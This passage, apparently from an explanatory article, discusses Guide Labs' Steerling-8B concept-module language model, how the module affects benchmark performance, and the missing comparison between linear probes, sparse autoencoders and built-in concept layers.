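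The best evidence of how the concept module affects performance comes from smaller models that Guide Labs trained with and without it, using amounts of computation that spanned three orders of magnitude. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the models differ in much more than the concept module.

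### The comparison that is still missing

Guide Labs object that a probe can read a concept that the network doesn't use. They make a similar objection to sparse autoencoders, which search a finished network for features without concept labels. They cite work in which random versions of these autoencoders did as well as trained ones at detecting concepts with a few features. Abdelwahab and colleagues object that researchers can't choose in advance which concepts a sparse autoencoder will find, whereas a probe starts from a chosen concept. Neither argument shows whether a linear probe reads a given concept less accurately than a built-in concept layer.

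No matched comparison at this scale appears to have been published. Such a comparison would test a standard language model with linear probes against a model of the same design with a concept layer, using the same concept labels and test text for both. The closest result comes from Sun and colleagues, whose baseline was a fine-tuned classifier. Guide Labs already have most of what such a test requires, including models trained without the concept module and labels for the whole training set. They could fit probes to those models and score both methods on human-labelled passages.
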